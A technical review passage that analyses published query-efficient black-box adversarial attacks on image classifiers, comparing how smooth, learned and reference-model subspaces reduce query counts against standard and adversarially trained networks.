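Success on a robust target is more informative than failure. Greater distance alone can make a subspace fail by raising the threshold (ρ/ε)² above s, but a subspace can save queries only if it captures more of the gradient than a random one would.

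### Smooth patterns

An attacker can choose promising directions without a reference model by preferring smooth patterns. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted two existing attacks on ImageNet networks to low-frequency cosine waves. The boundary attack, a decision-based method, then needed about a quarter as many queries as before. NES, the random-direction method behind the targeted attack with a median of 11,550 queries, needed about half as many.

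Their white-box results give a rough estimate of the captured share, s. Inside a subspace, the distance to a flat boundary is ρ/√s, so the squared length of the smallest perturbation grows by a factor of 1/s. When Guo and colleagues confined the C&W attack to the lowest 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions, it still fooled the network on every image, and the average squared perturbation grew by a factor of 2.5. For 1/64 of the dimensions, s is therefore about 40%, and the saving is a factor of about 26.

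The measured savings, factors of two and four, are much smaller. Practical attacks use a fixed number of queries on each small step, which probably limits how much they gain from better directions. Restricting the search to too few dimensions can also make an attack fail. With 147 dimensions, the C&W attack succeeded on only 56% of images, even with full access to the gradient.

A share of 40% on a standard network is well above the 10% assumed in the earlier example of a low-frequency search. It also limits what adversarial training could add, because even if a robust network's gradient lay entirely inside this band, the saving would be only 2.5 times larger.

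The Bandits attack, from *Prior Convictions*, uses smoothness in a cruder way. It builds the perturbation on a coarse grid and enlarges it to the size of the image, so that all the pixels in a tile change together. It also carries its gradient estimate from one step to the next. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) tested Bandits on an Inception-v3 with 268,203 inputs, using a 50 × 50 grid with 7,500 free values. The median number of queries fell from 800 with NES to 222 with Bandits, and the failure rate fell from 19.3% to 4.2%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tiles from that of the reused estimates.

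On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues saw no gain from a coarse grid and left it out. This agrees with the frequency measurements, in which perturbations of a standard CIFAR-10 network spread almost evenly over all frequencies, so a smooth subspace captures little more of the gradient than a random subspace of the same size. Adversarial training concentrates CIFAR-10 gradients at low frequencies, so the same grid should save queries against an adversarially trained network.

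### Gradients borrowed from other networks

Before turning to reference models, Yan and colleagues tried random subspaces of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. Neither the failure rate nor the number of queries changed much once the subspace had more than about 500 dimensions. They took this as a sign that the problem has a low intrinsic dimension, but the one-step model predicts the same result for gradients with no low-dimensional structure, because a random subspace keeps k/s equal to d. The subspace only has to be large enough to clear the threshold, and 500 dimensions capture about a sixth of the gradient's squared length on average.

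They then replaced the random directions with the gradients of up to nine reference networks, computed at the image under attack. To see how well these matched the target's true gradient, they projected it onto the space spanned by the reference gradients and measured the squared length of the residual, 1 − s. The residual was smaller than with the same number of random directions, and the attack failed less often.

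A few reference gradients can capture much more of the target's gradient than the same number of random directions. Nine random directions capture only 0.3% of a CIFAR-10 gradient. Nine perpendicular reference gradients would capture 9% if each had a cosine of 0.1 with the target's gradient, a figure chosen for illustration. Yan and colleagues note that the gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular, so each new network adds a mostly new direction.

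The table gives the median number of queries for successful attacks, with the failure rate in brackets. The reference networks for the CIFAR-10 target were trained on only 2,000 images, none of which were in the target's training set.

| Target | NES | Bandits | Subspace Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,300 (3.5%) | 266 (1.2%) | 60 (0.3%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 800 (19.3%) | 222 (4.2%) | 96 (1.1%) |
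| Inception-v3 trained on one-step examples | 800 (30.5%) | 270 (3.2%) | 96 (2.6%) |

The attack needed far fewer queries still when the reference networks were trained on the target's own 50,000 training images. In a version without random variation in the reference networks, the median fell from 48 queries to 12 and the failure rate from 9.6% to 1.4%. The overlap between standard networks therefore depends partly on their training data. Randomly switching off units in the reference networks, which produces more varied gradients, reduced the 9.6% failure rate to 0.3%. This drop would be expected if the original gradients captured too little of the target's gradient on some images and the extra directions raised the captured share above the threshold.

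In the last row of the table, the median stayed at 96 with standard reference networks. This result does not show what happens to shared directions after PGD training, because the attacked network was not robust enough. It had one-step training, which is weak, and Bandits still fooled it on nearly 97% of images with a budget of 0.05.

Subspace Attack also recomputes the reference gradients at each step, so it could succeed even if gradients at different images shared no directions. Attacks that fix their search space in advance are a better test of whether images share gradient directions.

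### Learned patterns and robust targets

TREMBA mostly meets that condition. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, Huang and Zhang (2019) trained a network to compress an image into a short list of numbers and then expand the list into a perturbation that fools a source network (their term for a reference model). To attack a new target, the attacker keeps the second half of this network fixed and searches only over the list. The image affects the starting list but not the range of patterns the network can produce.

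On four standard ImageNet networks, with standard source networks, TREMBA needed 7 to 14 times fewer queries than NES. Huang and Zhang also report savings of more than 50% on defended models, but the sources in those experiments were robust too. On CIFAR-10, the source was an adversarially trained wide ResNet from Mądry's group, and the target was a ResNeXt trained by the same method. On ImageNet, source and target were both adversarially trained networks with extra layers that remove noise from their internal features. The experiments therefore test whether robust models share search directions with each other, and don't show whether directions learned from ordinary networks carry over to robust ones.

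The table gives average queries for untargeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, with success rates in brackets. The autoencoder in AutoZOOM was trained only to reconstruct images, so the attack uses no information about any classifier.

| Target | NES | AutoZOOM | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard networks, ImageNet | 872 to 1,255 (about 100%) | 3,754 to 5,184 (94% to 96%) | 61 to 183 (100%) |
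| Robust ResNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 24,521 (32.2%) | 14,870 (33.7%) | 2,528 (42.7%) |
| Robust ResNeXt-101, ImageNet | 26,526 (29.7%) | 14,605 (38.8%) | 5,985 (49.6%) |

TREMBA's lead over NES on the robust models comes partly from how Huang and Zhang calculate averages. For each additional image an attack would have to break to match the best attack's success rate, they count the full cap of 50,000 queries. Without these added queries, the averages over successful attacks on the robust ImageNet target are about 10,200 queries for NES and 5,300 for TREMBA, a factor of two instead of more than four. The smaller factor understates TREMBA's advantage, because TREMBA broke many images that NES could not, and those were probably harder. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 16,200 queries for NES and 2,528 for TREMBA, so most of the saving remains.

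Directions learned from one robust network therefore save queries on another, even one with a different architecture. On ImageNet, they seem to save fewer queries than directions learned from standard networks save on standard targets, though the networks differ in too many ways for a precise comparison. On standard targets, TREMBA kept its advantage when Huang and Zhang varied the size of the search space for competing attacks, so the advantage must depend on which directions it searches, not just how many.

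AutoZOOM's results are even harder to reconcile with lost structure. On standard ImageNet networks, it took three to six times as many queries as NES and failed more often, so its image-like patterns were poor search directions. On both robust targets, however, it needed fewer queries than NES and succeeded on more images. Excluding failures, it averaged about 4,000 queries on the robust ImageNet network, compared with 10,200 for NES. AutoZOOM's search space contains no information about classifiers, yet it was more useful relative to the full space when the target was robust.

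Huang and Zhang suspect that AutoZOOM's low-frequency perturbations work better on defended models, which agrees with the measured spectra. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, cited by Guo and colleagues, found that low-frequency perturbations also transfer much better to defended models, while restricting perturbations to high frequencies does not help in this way. The AutoZOOM evidence covers only two robust targets, and its autoencoder may have hurt its performance on standard networks for other reasons. Still, we would expect the reversal if adversarial training makes gradients smoother and more image-like, and we would expect the opposite if it removed all usable structure.

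Using a robust source did not always help. P-RGF, an attack that mixes the source's gradient at the current image with random directions, succeeded on 32.5% of images against the robust ImageNet network, slightly more than NES. On the robust CIFAR-10 network it succeeded on 22.4%, well below the 32.2% for NES. It also did much worse than NES on standard MNIST networks, so the method itself may work poorly on small images.

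### Exchanging standard references for robust ones

Huang and Zhang did not try standard source models against their robust targets. Djilani and colleagues compared standard and robust source models on ImageNet, using several attacks with an L∞ budget of 4/255. They attacked the same targets with both kinds of source, so the distance from each image to the target's boundary stayed the same. The table shows success rates for BASES and GHOST, which makes random variations of a single source network and sends only the finished image to the target.

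| Attack | Target | Standard references | Robust references |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | Standard ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| BASES | Robust Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |
| GHOST | Standard ResNet-50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| GHOST | Robust Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |

Each target was easier to fool with references trained in the same way as itself. If distance alone explained the results, one set of references should have worked better on both targets. The result is therefore strong evidence that adversarial training changes which directions matter, and that different robust networks share the new directions to some extent.

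In the BASES comparison, resemblance between the references and the target may explain part of the difference. The robust references included a Swin-B, a smaller version of the target that the same research group had trained in the same way, while the standard references were ten networks of many kinds. Such a close resemblance can't explain the GHOST result. GHOST used a single WideResNet-101-2, a convolutional network, and replacing its standard version with the robust one raised the attack's success against the Swin-L, a transformer, about fifteenfold.

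The LGV attack provides a useful control because it removes the reference network's robustness as a side effect. LGV continues training a reference network at a high learning rate and collects a series of slightly different networks along the way. When Djilani and colleagues tested ten networks that LGV had made from a robust reference, none had any robust accuracy left, while the corresponding GHOST networks kept 51.5% on average. The LGV networks fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 81.34% of images, almost as many as the 87.39% for standard references, and brought little improvement against robust targets. Both attacks started from the same architecture and weights, so the useful directions seem to depend on whether the reference network is still robust, although the extra training may have changed other things too.

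Djilani and colleagues also compared gradients directly by calculating the cosine between a reference network's gradient and a target's at each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of robust targets were more closely aligned with those of robust references than with those of standard ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. This supports the view that adversarial training replaces one shared gradient structure with another.

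"Replaces" may be too strong, though. With robust references, TREMBA still fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 67.54% of images, compared with 89.56% for standard references. If adversarial training mainly removes off-manifold sensitivity, directions from robust networks should still capture a small part of a standard gradient, which is enough to cross the decision boundary when it is close.

Distance also helps explain why the exchange is so lopsided. The cosine between two gradients is the same whichever network serves as the reference. But if a standard and a robust gradient have a cosine of 0.2, following one instead of the other succeeds at ρ/ε = 0.1 and fails at 0.7. As expected, BASES did far better with robust references on the standard ResNet-50 (17.94%) than with standard references on the robust Swin-L (1.26%). The improvement after the exchange, with the target unchanged, is much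 better evidence than the failure of standard references on a robust target, which would be weak evidence by itself.

The cosines, like GHOST and BASES, depend on agreement between networks at the same image. Universal perturbations test most directly whether networks share directions across images. They and LGV were the only two attacks for which robust references did not consistently improve success against robust targets by at least two percentage points. Against the standard ResNet-50, universal perturbations succeeded 7.11% of the time with standard references and 0.73% with robust ones. Robust networks may therefore share directions mainly at the same image. But universal perturbations were weak even against a standard network, so the larger distance alone could prevent them from working on a robust one.

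All these figures are success rates, which don't measure how many queries an image takes. GHOST sends the target no search queries. The BASES results come closer to measuring query counts, because the attack gets only 20 rounds of feedback from the target. With robust references, it fooled the Swin-L on 12.55% of images within those 20 rounds, while Square Attack fooled it on 8.65% with up to 1,000 queries. Even if each round takes a few queries, attacks with good reference models need far fewer queries on this robust target. Good reference models can't make the target easy to fool, because even AutoAttack succeeds on only about a quarter of images.

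With standard sources, by contrast, quadrupling the number of search steps raised TREMBA's success on a robust ResNet-50 only from 3.56% to 5.24%.

### A subspace learned from a standard network

Liu and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. A search space they learned from a DenseNet-121, which they do not describe as robust, also helped attacks against robust targets. They computed the network's gradients on 9,000 ImageNet photographs, gave extra weight to the parts of each image that mattered most to the network's decision, and trained an autoencoder to compress the results. They then restricted several existing attacks to the patterns that the autoencoder's decoder can produce.

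Most of their experiments use decision-based attacks and measure the smallest successful perturbation found. Under the one-step model with a fixed number of queries, this perturbation is proportional to ρ√d in the full space and to ρ√(k/s) in a subspace. The distance ρ again cancels in the ratio of the first to the second, and the square of that ratio is the saving ds/k. The table gives median distances for the HopSkipJump attack. The brackets show the accuracy left at a fixed perturbation budget of 2 for the L2 rows and 4/255 for the L∞ rows.

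| Target | Norm | Plain attack | Restricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, birds | L2 | 2.64 (66%) | 0.82 (20%) |
| TRADES-trained ResNet-50, birds | L2 | 2.95 (74%) | 0.88 (24%) |
| Standard Vision Transformer, ImageNet | L2 | 1.63 (39%) | 1.07 (20%) |
| Standard ResNet-34, cars | L2 | 2.94 (73%) | 2.51 (59%) |
| Robust ResNet-18, ImageNet | L∞ | 0.02 (58%) | 0.01 (47%) |
| Robust wide ResNet, ImageNet | L∞ | 0.04 (76%) | 0.03 (59%) |

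For the standard bird classifier, the distance fell by a factor of 3.2, which corresponds to using about a tenth as many queries. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' query counts, in which the plain attack took about 10,000 queries to bring accuracy down to 66% and the restricted one took fewer than 1,000. On the birds, a version of the score-based Bandits attack reduced the distance by a similar factor, from 11.18 to 2.73. Its distances are much larger than those of HopSkipJump, even though it uses more of the target's output, so plain Bandits was probably a weak baseline.

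The ratio for the TRADES-trained bird classifier was 3.4, so the subspace worked just as well on it as on the standard classifier. But the TRADES-trained network doesn't look robust. Liu and colleagues trained it against L2 perturbations of length 5, yet the restricted attack fooled it on half of the images with perturbations shorter than 0.88, and its median distances are only about 10% greater than the standard classifier's. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how well the subspace works on networks that adversarial training has made hard to fool.

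The robust ImageNet networks are better tests, and the gains on them look smaller. On the ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 58% under the plain attack to 46% or 47% under the restricted attack, depending on how the researchers weighted the gradients. Djilani and colleagues found that AutoAttack, at the same budget, succeeds on 50.53% of images for what appears to be the same published network, which leaves accuracy at about 49%. The restricted attack had therefore reached the white-box limit, within sampling error. The gain was modest mostly because the plain attack had missed few breakable images.

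Small differences are unreliable at these sample sizes. Liu and colleagues used 100 images for each standard model, plus another 1,000 for the Vision Transformer, and don't give a separate number for the robust models. With 100 images, an accuracy near 50% has an uncertainty of about ±10 percentage points. The bird results are far outside that range. For the robust ResNet-18, the uncertainty is almost as large as the gain, although attacking the same images both times makes the difference more reliable than either figure alone. The median L∞ distances have only two decimal places, too few to calculate a saving.

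Gains also vary widely among standard models. On the car classifier, the distance fell by only 15%, a saving of about a factor of 1.4. A smaller gain on a robust ImageNet network than on a standard bird classifier therefore can't be attributed to adversarial training, especially since the norm, dataset and architecture also differed.

It is unclear why a subspace from a standard network reaches the white-box limit on a robust ResNet-18, when TREMBA with standard sources fooled the same network on only 4.06% of images. The two methods probably learn different things from their reference models. TREMBA learns patterns that fool particular networks, while the autoencoder of Liu and colleagues learns to reproduce gradients in general. Its decoder builds gradients up from a coarse grid with small convolutional filters, so it may mostly favour smooth, locally coherent patterns, whatever gradients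 it was trained on.

Two of their other results support the same conclusion. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, the plain attack reached a median distance of 1.81. A subspace learned from ImageNet photographs reduced this to about 0.6, and one learned from photographs of faces reduced it to about 0.76. Faces should have been much less useful if the benefit came from directions specific to recognising birds, or even objects in general.

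Liu and colleagues also compared the autoencoder with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For gradients, these are nearly the leading eigenvectors of the gradient covariance. They searched the subspace spanned by the top 9,024 components of the same DenseNet-121 gradients. This attack did about as well as the plain one and much worse than the autoencoder version. They conclude that gradients occupy a curved space, which a linear method like PCA can't describe.

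This result is awkward for the idea that gradients share a few linear directions, because PCA is the standard way to find such directions. In the one-step model, a 9,024-dimensional subspace that saves no queries captures only about 6% of the target's gradient, the same as a random subspace. If a few strong directions had carried 30% of the gradient for both classifiers, the search should have needed about one-fifth as many queries.

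The test is less decisive than it could have been because it used far too many components (9,024). If each of the 9,000 photographs supplied one gradient, the gradients span at most 9,000 directions, so PCA discarded nothing and the weakest directions took up most of the search. A few shared directions that captured 10% of the gradient would hardly have shown up in the results, although searching only those would have taken very few queries on a standard model. Liu and colleagues did not report searching only the top 100 components or comparing their autoencoder with an ordinary low-frequency band.
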